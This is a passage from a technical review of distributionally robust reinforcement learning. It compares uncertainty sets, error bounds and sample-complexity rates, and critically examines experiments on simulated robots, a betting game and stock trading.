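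Zhou and colleagues prove convergence for a linear critic if the radius ρ is small enough. For m = 2, the proof requires ρ < (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Their experiments use neural networks and a radius more than thirty times as large.

In a deterministic simulator, all next states sampled from the same state and action are identical, so the adversary has only one to choose from. The simulated robots in these experiments are deterministic, so Zhou and colleagues add small random disturbances to the actions. The size of this noise determines which next states the uncertainty set can contain. A stiffer joint in the real robot may lead to states that the noise never produces.

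For deterministic simulators, the same paper proposes another set, based on an integral probability metric, which compares two distributions by the largest difference in mean for any function in a chosen class. With a linear value function, the worst mean is the nominal mean minus ρ times the norm of the weights (excluding the constant term), so one next state is enough to estimate it. But the subtracted amount is the same for every state-action pair, so it doesn't change which action a backup ranks highest. For neural networks, the paper subtracts a similar penalty on the network's weights.

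#### Sampling from an estimated worst model

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, also reweight a batch of draws, but they aim to approximate the KL worst case. Their method, EWoK, changes the simulator and leaves the learning algorithm alone. At each step,

1. the agent chooses an action, and the simulator draws N possible next states;
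2. EWoK selects one of them with probability proportional to exp(−V(s′)/κ), where κ plays the role of the dual variable β;
3. the agent continues from the selected state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the transition.

The paper's formula subtracts the batch's average value from each V(s′), but normalization cancels this. More important, κ is the same for all state-action pairs, so EWoK penalizes divergence at a fixed rate instead of limiting it to a fixed radius.

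In the running example with κ = 7.88, the average value of the selected state is 7.4 for N = 1, 6.83 for N = 2 and about 6.1 for N = 10. It approaches the KL worst mean, 5.91, as N grows. Wang and colleagues found in experiments on simulated walking robots that a small N gave only a limited improvement over ordinary training, and that raising N did not always help further.

In EWoK, the agent continues from the selected state, so it visits bad states more often and learns how to act in them. In the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, the agent instead continues from a uniformly chosen draw, so its experience still follows the nominal model. When bad states are rare, EWoK can reduce the exploration problem that Lu and colleagues describe, but it cannot reach a state that the simulator never draws.

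### Neighbouring states

Hwang and Hong start from the opposite concern, that an adversary with access to the whole state space is too powerful. They give the example of a drone in a gust of wind, which may end up somewhere nearby but not at an arbitrary point in the space. Their set modifies the contamination set, in which the next state follows p with probability 1 − ρ and the adversary chooses it otherwise. The adversary may now choose only among neighbours, meaning states that the nominal model can reach from the current state in one step under some action. In terms of rewards, the backup is

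r + γ[(1 − ρ)E_p[V(s′)] + ρ × (the lowest V among the neighbours)].

Suppose an action leads to states with values 10 and 6 with equal probability, and another action from the same state can lead to a state with value 2. If an adversary chooses the next state with probability ρ = 0.2, and can pick any state that either action can reach, the worst-case mean for the first action is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. It would be 7.6 if the adversary could pick only from the first action's own next states, and 6.4 if it could pick a distant state with value 0.

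The restriction affects the policy as well as the values. In a grid world with a cliff, an adversary that can choose any state in the space can send the agent over the cliff from any square. Every target then includes the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to keep away from the edge. With the neighbouring-state set, only the targets for squares next to the cliff include this penalty directly.

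In a finite space, the agent can record the neighbours it observes. For continuous spaces, Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. At every step, both agents act from the same state in the training environment. If the robust agent reaches s′ and the pessimistic agent reaches x′, the robust target is

r + γ[(1 − ρ)V(s′) + ρV(x′)].

This replaces the search over neighbours with one additional simulated step. If V is accurate, the result is too high unless x′ is always a worst neighbour. It may not be, because the pessimistic agent's action can lead to several next states and x′ is only one of them. That agent also looks for states from which it can keep doing harm, whereas the backup requires the state from which the robust agent would do worst.

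Unlike the double-sampling set, this one works in a deterministic simulator, because different actions still lead to different states. In that case, it amounts to letting an opponent choose the action with probability ρ. This reasonably models faulty motors or gusts that push like a motor. It is less suitable for changes in mass or friction, which may lead to states that no action could reach in the training environment.

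### A target in itself or a poor approximation

The double-sampling set shows that the same calculation can be exact or biased, depending on what it is supposed to estimate. If the adversary's ball around the uniform distribution uses KL divergence with ρ = 0.1 and m = 2, the average target in the running example is 6.72 before reward and discount, which is also the average KL plug-in estimate from two next states. This value is exactly right for the double-sampling set, but 0.81 too high as an estimate of the worst mean over the KL ball around p.

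Zhou and colleagues have good reasons to treat their set as a target in itself. It does not depend on the value function, every state-action pair has its own set, and the robust backup is well defined. If the nominal model is linear in known features, the backup of any value function is linear in the same features, which is not generally true of the usual balls. The KL ball is not especially realistic either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they test, such as a different pole length or joint damping, do not match the assumptions of a KL ball.

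However, a set that is easy to sample from may exclude the change the designer cares about. Suppose deployment raises the probability of state 0 from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of state 10 by the same amount. The KL divergence is 0.049, so a KL ball with ρ = 0.1 contains this change. A double-sampling set with m = 2 excludes it at every radius, because two draws include state 0 with probability only 0.19. If the other two states both had value 10, the mean after the change would be 8, but the worst mean in the set would be 8.1 even at the largest radius.

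The batch size m is therefore part of the uncertainty set, and ρ is hard to interpret without it. Treating this set as the target is reasonable if the designer chooses m and ρ together and checks that the set contains the changes expected at deployment. If the aim is to protect against all distributions in a KL ball, a small batch gives overly optimistic values, and the designer should increase m until the values stop falling.

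Zhou's and Wang's methods need repeated draws from the same state-action pair, and Hwang and Hong's method needs a second action from the same state. An offline dataset with one next state per pair does not provide these samples. A learned model of the environment can generate them, but if the data contain no bad outcomes, the probability the model assigns to such outcomes depends on how it extrapolates.

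## How far can the learned value be from the true robust value?

An error in one robust backup carries over into every later round. The largest possible effect on the final values follows from the contraction property. Let T be the exact robust backup and Q\* its fixed point, the true robust Q-function. An algorithm applies an estimated backup T̂ instead. If T̂ is also a γ-contraction with fixed point Q̂, then

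‖Q̂ − Q\*‖ ≤ ‖T̂Q\* − TQ\*‖ / (1 − γ),

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute difference over all state-action pairs. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, build their error bounds on this inequality. The derivation is the same as for the accumulated plug-in bias. Since Q\* doesn't depend on the data, results about a backup of a fixed value function are enough here.

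In fitted Q-iteration, T̂ includes a regression and may not be a contraction, so the error is bounded round by round. If each new Q-function differs from the exact backup of the previous one by at most e, the error after K rounds is at most γ^K times the initial error plus e/(1 − γ).

The learned policy's loss can be larger than the error in the learned values. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the values are eventually off by at most about 0.1. An action can then look best even though it is up to 0.2 worse than another. If the policy makes such a mistake at every step, it loses up to 0.2/(1 − γ) = 20.

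### Four sources of error

In robust fitted Q-iteration, four things limit the accuracy of a round:

- The dataset holds only N random next states, so both regressions have sampling error. It shrinks like 1/√N.
- The class of dual functions may not contain a good enough g. The targets are then too low, however large N is.
- The class of Q-functions may not contain the robust backup of the current Q-function. This error doesn't depend on N either.
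- Regression makes errors small on average over the data distribution μ, but a policy may often visit pairs that are rare under μ. More transitions from the same μ leave this mismatch unchanged, whereas data from other policies can reduce it.

More data can help indirectly with the two approximation errors, because a larger dataset allows richer function classes without overfitting.

### The bound for robust fitted Q-iteration

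Panaganti and colleagues combine these errors in one theorem. Let J(π) be the robust return of policy π, averaged over initial states, π\* the best robust policy and π_K the policy after K rounds. F and G are the classes of Q-functions and dual functions, and |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in them. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, J(π\*) − J(π_K) is at most the sum of

- γ^K / (1 − γ)²,
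- √C (√(6ε_c) + γε_dual) / (1 − γ)², and
- 16 / (ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18 C log(2|F||G|/δ) / N).

The first term accounts for the error from running a limited number of rounds. For γ = 0.99, it falls below 1 after 917 rounds. The second term accounts for the approximation errors and the third for the sampling error. The theorem formally applies to finite state and action spaces, but the number of states does not appear in the bound.

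The constant C comes from an assumption called concentratability. For every policy and every state-action pair, the pair's frequency under the policy, with later steps discounted, is at most √C times its frequency in the data. If some policy visits a pair ten times as often as it appears in the data, √C is at least 10, and the second and third terms are at least ten times as large as for C = 1. The assumption can fail when actions are continuous. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state, so if the data distribution μ spreads its probability smoothly over actions, the ratio of the policy's frequency to the data's is infinite.

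Because of the fail-state, the assumption only has to cover visits under the nominal model, not under the worst-case models. With the lowest value fixed at 0, the total-variation backup clips V and averages the result under p. Clipping never widens the gap between two value functions, so their backups differ by at most γ times the average gap under p. Errors therefore spread along nominal transitions. This argument fails for KL, where the worst case can multiply the weight of a rare state by thousands.

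Approximate completeness requires that, for every Q-function in F, some function in F approximates its robust backup with a mean squared error of at most ε_c. Enlarging F can make this harder, because F must then also approximate the backups of the added functions. A class that approximates the ordinary backup well may approximate the robust one poorly. For example, suppose the state s lies between 0 and 1, and the next state has value 1 with probability s and value 0 otherwise. The average next-state value is s, which is a straight line, but the worst mean over a total-variation ball of radius ρ is (s − ρ)₊, which has a kink. For ρ = 0.2 and states spread evenly, the best straight-line fit has a root-mean-square error of only 0.037. At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, an error of that size adds about 900 to the bound.

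Approximate dual realizability is the earlier assumption that restricting g to G raises the smallest dual loss only slightly, by at most ε_dual. In the example of two pairs that share one dual variable, the increase was 0.5. At γ = 0.99, an increase of that size contributes 4,950 to the theorem's bound on the error in the learned value.

The sampling term is even larger. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1, C = 1, the logarithm equal to 10 and a million transitions, the factor in front of the root is 160 million and the root is about 0.0134. The term is therefore about 2.1 million, although no return can exceed 100.

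These inputs are optimistic. C = 1 requires every policy to visit all pairs in exactly the same proportions as the data. With δ = 0.05, a logarithm of 10 allows only about 550 combinations of a Q-function and a dual function. The dual network in the hopping-robot experiments has about 5,000 weights, and if each is a 32-bit number, the logarithm of |G| alone can reach about 111,000. Even with these inputs, the sampling term falls to 1 only after about 5 × 10^18 transitions.

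The proof first bounds the average error of the Q-function, then multiplies by 2/(1 − γ), or 200, to bound the loss of the policy. This puts the bound on the values at about 11,000, which is still useless as a guarantee for a particular run. The theorem does give useful rates. Quadrupling the number of transitions halves the sampling term. For a fixed accuracy in the return, N grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 multiplies N by 64.

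### The factor 1/ρ

By the same theorem, reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 100 times as many transitions to keep the same error bound. But a smaller ρ brings the problem closer to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, for which Panaganti and colleagues cite a comparable bound that does not depend on ρ. The increase therefore comes from how the bound is proved.

The factor 1/ρ in the sampling term can be traced to the range of the dual functions. Two of the three powers of 1/(1 − γ) come from errors accumulating over time. The remaining factor, 1/(ρ(1 − γ)), has the same form as the upper limit on g, 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), which is higher than necessary. Lowering this limit to 1/(1 − γ) should remove 1/ρ from the proof. At ρ = 0.1, the range would become 20 times smaller, which would reduce the sampling term from 2.1 million to about 107,000.

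Later bounds for total variation do not grow without limit. For their online algorithm and tasks of H steps, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the number of samples is, up to constants, at most

H⁵ × min(H, 1/ρ)² × d × log(|F||G|T/δ) / ε²,

where T is the number of samples itself and d is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. With H = 100, the factor min(H, 1/ρ)² is 100 at ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.001 it is still 10,000, whereas 1/ρ² is a million. Jiao and Li's bound for a single trajectory has a similar cap.

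The two algorithms are not directly comparable. Ghosh and colleagues do not need concentratability, because their agent collects its own data, but their result requires ε_c and ε_dual to be zero. The dimension d also depends on the robust backup, so it may change with ρ.

### Known dynamics with unknown noise

For continuous states, Wang and colleagues find the best possible rates in a more favourable setting. The next state is f(s, a, w), where the designer knows f, and w is random noise with an unknown distribution. The agent has n independent observations of the noise. As in Yang's method, the ball is centred on the noise distribution.

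One of their examples is a workshop that makes goods to order. Each job needs one unit of work, and the manager chooses the service rate a. If the current job waits for a time s and the next order arrives after a gap w, the next waiting time is s + 1/a − w, or 0 if this is negative. The gap is the noise. If we observe a gap of 1.5, we know that a waiting time of 2 with service rate 1 would lead to 1.5, and that a waiting time of 5 with service rate 2 would lead to 4, even if the workshop has never been in that state. So n observed gaps give n next states for every state-action pair, which removes the problem of having only one per pair. However, a log of states and actions is not always enough to recover the noise. When the next waiting time is 0, we can infer only that the gap was at least s + 1/a.

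The estimator puts the empirical distribution of the noise at the centre of the ball and solves the robust Bellman equation exactly. For bounded Wasserstein costs, the largest error over all states shrinks like n^(−1/2), with a constant that grows roughly as the square root of the state's dimension. Wang and colleagues assume that states and actions are bounded and that the value of the next state changes at a limited rate as the state s and action a change. Nearby state-action pairs then have similar errors, so bounding the error on a fine grid bounds it everywhere.

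They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate for every noise distribution. However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With one-dimensional states and actions, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and a largest transport cost of 1, the upper bound is above 9,700 after a million observations. The lower bound, from a similar one-dimensional problem, is about 0.003. The upper bound also contains the factor 1/ρ.

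The same rates hold whether or not the adversary sees the agent's current action before choosing the noise distribution. An adversary that sees the action suits a market that reacts to a trade, while one that doesn't suits customers whose arrival times don't depend on the manager's choice. If the adversary doesn't see the action, the agent may do better by choosing its actions at random, and the proof for this case requires a finite set of actions.

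#### Rates for divergence balls

For likelihood-ratio distances, the rate depends on how heavily the distance penalizes large ratios. Wang and colleagues use a family of φ-divergences with

φ(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)), for k > 1.

This divergence is half the chi-square divergence at k = 2 and approaches KL as k approaches 1. With k′ = k/(k − 1), the error shrinks like n^(−1/max(k′, 2)), up to a factor of √(log n), and the lower bound has the same exponent. That exponent is −1/2 for every k of 2 or more.

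| k | Error shrinks like | Increase in n that halves the error | Worst-case weight of a one-in-a-million outcome, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 0.045% |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 0.18% |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 0.45% |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 0.81% |
| KL limit | not covered | not covered | 1.19% |

At k = 2, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.2. The last column helps explain the exponents. If a bad outcome has a small nominal probability x, the adversary can raise it to roughly a constant times x^(1/k′). A sample of n observations misses the outcome with probability of about 0.37 when x = 1/n and always when x = 0, so no estimator can reliably tell the two cases apart. Their worst-case means differ by roughly n^(−1/k′), so any estimator must have an error of that order in at least one of them. When k is 2 or more, this error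 is no larger than the usual n^(−1/2) error in estimating an average.

As k approaches 1, the exponent falls towards zero. The theorem doesn't cover KL itself, but the same comparison suggests that the error shrinks only like 1/log n. This is consistent with the n^(−1/2) results for KL in finite spaces, because those results fix the smallest probability p_min before n grows, whereas the lower bound covers all noise distributions, including ones whose rarest outcome has probability 1/n.

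### Mixtures of models that can each be sampled

Li and colleagues obtain a guarantee for continuous states without knowing the dynamics, but they replace the ball with an uncertainty set built from K transition models, such as simulators of low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the adversary chooses a weighted mixture of these models. The agent can sample from every model, so this method, unlike the others here, also has data from the bad environments.

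The algorithm evaluates a policy by alternating between two steps. First, it holds the adversary's weights fixed and estimates Q(s, a, k), the value of action a in state s when model k generates the next state. This is an ordinary estimation problem, so combining the backup with a linear fit doesn't destroy the contraction, which can happen with a robust backup. The algorithm then gives more weight to the models with low estimated values. To improve the policy, it solves a small game at each state it visits, with one row per action and one column per model.

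Reaching accuracy ε takes a total number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can have a better rate, because if all K models are identical, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which already requires 1/ε² samples. The theorem assumes linear features that are not redundant, a finite set of actions and a process that quickly forgets its starting state. It places no limit on the discount factor or on how different the K models are.

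The guaranteed error ε cannot go below a minimum that depends on the features. Let ε_approx be the largest error of the linear approximation over all states, actions, models and policies. For evaluating a policy, ε must be at least 8ε_approx/(1 − γ). For finding a policy, it must be at least 128D²ε_approx/(1 − γ)³, where D is at least 1 and measures how unevenly policies visit the states. With γ = 0.99 and D = 1, an approximation error of one millionth makes the second minimum 128, which is above the largest possible return, so the 1/ε² rate gives no useful guarantee at any sample size.

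Li and colleagues also show how to approximate a φ-divergence ball over physical parameters. For a drone, one can draw K wind conditions from historical records, treat each as a model and let the adversary reweight them. If the models vary smoothly with the state, the error from using K conditions shrinks like 1/√K and does not depend on the size of the state space. Li and colleagues leave φ-divergence and Wasserstein balls around the next-state distribution itself to future work.

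### Critics that use a learned transition model

Huang and colleagues give guarantees for such Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square balls in continuous state and action spaces. Their method first fits a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples, to n_x offline transitions. In each round, it collects n new state-action pairs under the current policy, draws m next states from the learned model for each pair, and computes a plug-in backup from each pair's m draws.

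The critic, the network that estimates Q, minimizes the difference between its squared error on these targets and the smallest squared error a second network can reach on them. Random noise in the targets affects both errors equally and cancels on average, which avoids the double-sampling problem. The plug-in bias and the learned model's error remain.

The effect of an inaccurate model on the worst-case mean depends on which distance defines the ball. Huang and colleagues bound how much this mean changes when a learned distribution replaces p at the centre of the ball. The table applies their bounds to values between 0 and 100 with ρ = 0.1, omitting a constant factor from the chi-square bound.

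| Total-variation error of the learned model | Total variation or Wasserstein ball | Chi-square ball | KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

Making the model 100 times as accurate reduces the bound 100-fold for total variation and Wasserstein and tenfold for chi-square. For KL, the bound only halves from the second row to the third. A Wasserstein ball has another advantage when the next state is nearly deterministic. If the model predicts a single next state that is off by 0.001, its total-variation error is 1, the maximum, but its Wasserstein error is only 0.001. A second bound multiplies the Wasserstein error by 100/ρ and limits the change in the worst mean to 1.

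The bound for robust fitted Q-iteration grows without limit as ρ shrinks, but these bounds do not. For total variation and chi-square, the part of the bound that comes from using only m draws goes to 0 as ρ does, as it should.

If m and n_x are large enough, the gap between the last policy's robust return and the best return shrinks like n^(−2/((d+2)(d+3))), where n is the number of new transitions per round and d is the total number of state and action coordinates. With one state coordinate and one action coordinate, the rate is n^(−0.1), so halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many new transitions per round. With ten coordinates, it takes about 3 × 10^23 times as many. Wang and colleagues get a much faster rate of n^(−1/2), but they assume the dynamics are known.

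The required offline data grow faster still. With one state and one action coordinate and a smoothness parameter of 1 for the transition density, n_x must grow like n^2.75 for Wasserstein, total variation and chi-square. For KL, both m and n_x must grow like exp(n^(1/4)). At n = 10^8, these expressions are about 10^22 and 10^43. The exponential condition for KL is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so it doesn't prove that KL needs this many samples under these assumptions.

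Those assumptions are strong. The reward is known, and the offline data must cover the state-action pairs that each policy visits. Every policy must also take a uniformly random action with some probability, which prevents the infinite ratios that deterministic policies cause. Most restrictively, the nominal next-state density must be smooth and stay above a fixed positive number over the whole state space, so every region must be reachable in one step from every state-action pair. A walking robot doesn't satisfy this condition because it cannot move to an arbitrary position in one time step. No deterministic simulator satisfies it either.

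## What do experiments in continuous environments show?

When researchers change a simulated robot's physics, or move a trading agent from simulated to real prices, robust agents often perform better than ordinary ones. These experiments measure the return of the learned policy, and we can infer little from it about how accurate the backups are. Most of the control tasks are also deterministic, so they don't test whether a method can estimate a worst case from one random next state.

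### Robust fitted Q-iteration on simulated robots

Panaganti and colleagues tested robust fitted Q-iteration on three standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The other two tasks, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, use the physics simulator MuJoCo to model a one-legged robot and a two-legged runner.

The experiments mainly compare robust fitted Q-iteration with the ordinary version. Both build on batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) and pessimistic Q-learning (PQL), which use a network that imitates the actions in the dataset. The robust and ordinary versions learn from the same data with γ = 0.99 and differ only in the dual step and the target.

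The CartPole dataset has 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that acted at random 30 percent of the time. For Hopper, Panaganti and colleagues collected a million transitions in a similar way, but trained the collecting policy with a reduced motor range. They also used the public D4RL benchmark, which has a million transitions from a partly trained policy for each of the two robots.

| Task and data | ρ | Change at test time | Ordinary return | Robust return |
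|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, own dataset | 0.5 | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL | 0.5 | Joint damping changed by 30 percent | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, D4RL | 0.3 | A parameter changed by more than 50 percent | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On CartPole, with ρ = 0.5 and a 40 percent chance of a perturbed action at each step, the robust fitted Q-iteration agent earned 75 percent more reward than the ordinary one. It also did better when the pushing force or the pole length changed. It performed about as well as soft-robust DQN, an online method that trains on data from several models, but it used data from only one. On Hopper with a stiffer leg joint, it beat the corresponding soft-robust method and lost less performance than TD3, an ordinary online algorithm that did well near the nominal settings.

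On the D4RL data, the robust agent performed about the same as ordinary fitted Q-iteration when Hopper's motor range or thigh-joint stiffness changed, or when Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the data may not be representative for these parameters. The motor-range results support this explanation. The policy that collected the other Hopper dataset had trained with a reduced motor range, and when both agents learned from that dataset, the robust one did better under the same kind of change.

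Panaganti and colleagues chose the radius ρ by grid search between 0.2 and 0.6. If the search used the same perturbed simulators as the final test, it favoured the robust method, because the ordinary method has no radius to tune. For example, if five radii were equally good and their measured returns had independent normal errors, the highest measured return would exceed the true return by about 1.2 standard errors on average.

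Each plotted return is an average over 20 seeded runs, which some captions call episodes. If these runs are repeated evaluations of one trained policy, the plots don't show how much results vary between training runs.

### An online agent on CartPole

Ghosh and colleagues tested a practical version of their online method on CartPole, with a total-variation ball and episodes of up to 500 steps. The agent trained for 500 episodes in the nominal environment. It explored by taking random actions with a decreasing probability instead of keeping a set of candidate Q-functions, so the paper's regret bound doesn't apply to this version.

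They compared the robust agent with three non-robust agents: DQN, GOLF (a value-based method), and GOLF-DUAL, which has the same dual network as the robust agent but a radius of 0. Each result is an average over 20 episodes for each of three training seeds.

- When the pushing force fell by 40 to 80 percent, the robust agent averaged roughly 150 to 400 steps. DQN stayed below about 260, and the two GOLF agents were mostly between 60 and 380.
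- With pole lengths between 25 and 200 percent of the original, the robust agent stayed near 500, while the best non-robust agent ranged from about 330 to 480.
- With moderate action noise, the robust agent earned about 15 to 30 percent more than the best non-robust agent.

The overlap between the force results matters because there are only three training runs. The paper computes its 95 percent confidence intervals across seeds and episodes. If it treats all 60 episodes as independent, the intervals are too narrow, because the 20 episodes from each seed share a trained policy.

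Ghosh and colleagues say they chose the radius that performed best on the unchanged task. That rule should give a single radius, but they use ρ = 0.6 for action noise and ρ = 0.5 for the two physical changes. They also report the best of three values of another parameter, which controls how strictly the agent enforces the dual constraint, and the best value again depends on the type of change.

GOLF-DUAL is a useful control because it separates the effect of the radius from that of an extra network. However, the dual network's output can't exceed 10, while ordinary CartPole values approach 100 at γ = 0.99. Unless reward normalization brings those values below 10, the limit clips them and puts the control at a disadvantage.

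### Total variation in a deterministic simulator

The simulators for CartPole, Hopper and Half-Cheetah are deterministic, so each state-action pair has only one possible next state, s′. With a fail-state of value 0, the worst a total-variation adversary can do is move probability ρ from s′ to the fail-state. The exact robust backup is therefore

r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′).

A dual function that memorizes every transition gives this target. The target is correct here, though it would be too optimistic if transitions were random. Given V, one next state per state-action pair is enough to compute the robust backup exactly, so the plug-in bias is zero.

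The formula is also the ordinary backup with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.0009, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary agent. With exact fits, robust fitted Q-iteration on CartPole would be ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a very short horizon.

A short horizon can help for reasons unrelated to robustness. An error of e in each round of regression can grow to 100e in the final values at a discount factor of 0.99, but only to about 2e at 0.495. The robust agent may therefore do better partly because its value estimates accumulate less error. The network that imitates the dataset's actions can also partly compensate for the shorter horizon.

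Training an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.495, instead of the 0.99 used in the comparisons above, would test this explanation. If this agent matched the robust one, the gains would come from the lower discount factor. If it did worse, errors in the fitted dual function might explain the difference, since they lower the targets by different amounts in different states.

In Half-Cheetah, episodes don't end when the robot falls and rewards can be negative, so the lowest value in the state space need not be 0. The algorithm still uses 0, which makes even a perfectly fitted target too high if some states have negative values.

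### Changed simulators outside the ball

A good return in a changed simulator supports the theory directly only if that simulator belongs to the uncertainty set. Membership is easy to check for action noise. Suppose CartPole ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.4 and picks one of the two actions at random. Half of these random picks match the agent's choice, so the other action's next state occurs with probability 0.2. The total-variation distance is therefore 0.2, which is inside a ball with ρ = 0.5. Completely random actions give a distance of 0.5, equal to the ball's radius.

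In a deterministic simulator, by contrast, changes in force, pole length or joint stiffness usually move the next state to a slightly different point. The old and new distributions then have no outcome in common, so no total-variation ball with ρ below 1 around the old distribution contains the new one, however small the movement. Of the four kinds of ball, only a Wasserstein ball could contain it. The results for physical changes therefore show that the learned policies generalize beyond their uncertainty sets, which the theory doesn't predict.

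Even if a changed simulator lies inside the ball, a policy's return in it is only an upper bound on the policy's robust return, which is the minimum over all models in the ball. On CartPole with ρ = 0.5, for example, the adversary can make the pole fall with probability 0.5 at every step, so even the best policy lasts only two steps on average in the worst case, while the robust agents last for hundreds of steps in the tests.

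Ghosh and colleagues also compare their agent with OPROVI-TV, an algorithm for finite state spaces, which they describe as solving the robust Bellman equations exactly. With ρ = 0.6, their agent's returns under action noise were 100 to 400 percent higher than OPROVI-TV's. No policy can have a higher robust return than an exact solution to the same problem, so either the perturbed environments are not the worst case, or OPROVI-TV's table represents CartPole's continuous states too coarsely. In both cases, the higher returns don't show that the neural network learned the correct robust values.

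### A betting game with random transitions

The Sinkhorn method is harder to dismiss as equivalent to a lower discount factor, because its tests have random next states. Lu and colleagues first tested it in a game where the state is a number between 0 and 1. The agent can bet that the next number will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. A correct bet earns the difference between the two numbers, and a wrong bet loses that difference multiplied by a fixed factor.

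The agent knows how its bets affect the next number and that the initial number follows a beta distribution, but it has to estimate the distribution's two parameters from five samples. Lu and colleagues trained ordinary and robust DQN agents in the estimated model and tested them in the true one. They repeated this for 100 sets of five samples, with a million test steps for each. The table shows the average reward per step for a radius of ρ = 0.1 and a Sinkhorn regularization of δ = 0.0001.

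| Loss multiplier | Agent | Mean over games | Median game | 5 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| 1 | Robust | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.067 |
| 5 | Ordinary | 0.032 | 0.062 | −0.110 |
| 5 | Robust | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| 10 | Ordinary | −0.009 | 0.043 | −0.257 |
| 10 | Robust | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.009 |

With equal gains and losses, robustness lowers all three figures. With larger penalties for losses, it lowers the median reward but avoids the worst results, which raises the mean. The mean also depends on the radius ρ. With a loss multiplier of 5, it is 0.031 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.027 at ρ = 0.2, both slightly below the ordinary agent's 0.032. Raising δ to 0.01 at ρ = 0.1 lowers the 5 percent quantile from 0.015 to −0.034.

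Here the radius protects against sampling error, because the training distribution differs from the true one only in being estimated from five samples. With ρ = 0.1, the ball around the estimated initial distribution excludes the true one in at least about a third of games. The mean of five samples has a standard deviation of about 0.106, so it differs from the true mean by more than 0.1 in about a third of games. The Sinkhorn distance between the two distributions is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance, which is at least the difference between their means.

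### Trading the S&P 500

Lu and colleagues also trained agents to trade the S&P 500 stock index. Each agent sees the last 60 returns and chooses a position between −1 (betting the whole portfolio on a fall) and 1 (fully invested), in steps of 0.25. Transactions cost 0.05 percent. Training uses a generative model of past returns, and the uncertainty set is a Sinkhorn ball around the next return only.

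The ordinary and robust agents use the same code and five seeds, and differ only in how they compute the target. In the simulator, the ordinary agent earned an annual log return of 0.231, more than twice the index's 0.101. The robust agents earned between 0.131 and 0.191. The next table gives the results on real prices from 2021 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the interest rate divided by the volatility, and the drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak.

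| Strategy | Annual log return | Volatility | Drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | 0.123 | 0.170 | 25.4% | 0.585 |
| Ordinary DQN | 0.079 | 0.146 | 17.7% | 0.367 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.002, δ = 0.00005 | 0.079 | 0.109 | 11.7% | 0.507 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.003, δ = 0.00005 | 0.068 | 0.087 | 10.8% | 0.516 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.002, δ = 0.0001 | 0.065 | 0.112 | 15.0% | 0.362 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.003, δ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 0.414 |
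| Robust, ρ = 0.003, δ = 0.0003 | 0.067 | 0.098 | 11.8% | 0.444 |

All five robust versions had lower volatility and smaller drawdowns than the ordinary agent, and four had a higher Sharpe ratio, but none of the five earned more than the index. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which understated the market's growth. Robustness makes an agent more cautious, so it can't correct for a simulator that is already too pessimistic.

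Smaller positions explain much of the reduction in risk. If the ordinary agent's positions were about 60 percent of their actual size, its volatility would match that of the robust agent with ρ = 0.003 and δ = 0.00005, and its return would be roughly 0.06. The robust agent earned 0.068, so its advantage over this adjustment is less than one percentage point a year. Testing the ordinary agent with scaled-down positions would separate the benefit of better decisions from that of smaller positions.

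The evidence for a higher Sharpe ratio is also weak. With five years of data, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, while the largest difference between a robust agent and the ordinary one is 0.15. The agents trade the same index in the same period, so some of their errors cancel in the comparison. But using five training seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only one market history.

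The radius is large compared with typical returns. Lowering every daily log return by 0.002 would reduce a fully invested portfolio's annual log return by about 0.5, four times what the index earned. The Sinkhorn penalty uses up part of the radius, so the adversary's actual effect is smaller. Still, the agents trained for a much worse market than the one they traded in.

In another task, with five US stocks and continuous portfolio weights, Lu and colleagues show how the same target fits into an actor–critic method. This version also adds a reward for diversified portfolios and uses exploration noise that changes gradually. A non-robust control would need both additions to isolate the effect of robustness.

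The actor–critic paper of Huang and colleagues is purely theoretical and leaves numerical tests to future work.

### Testing the backup directly

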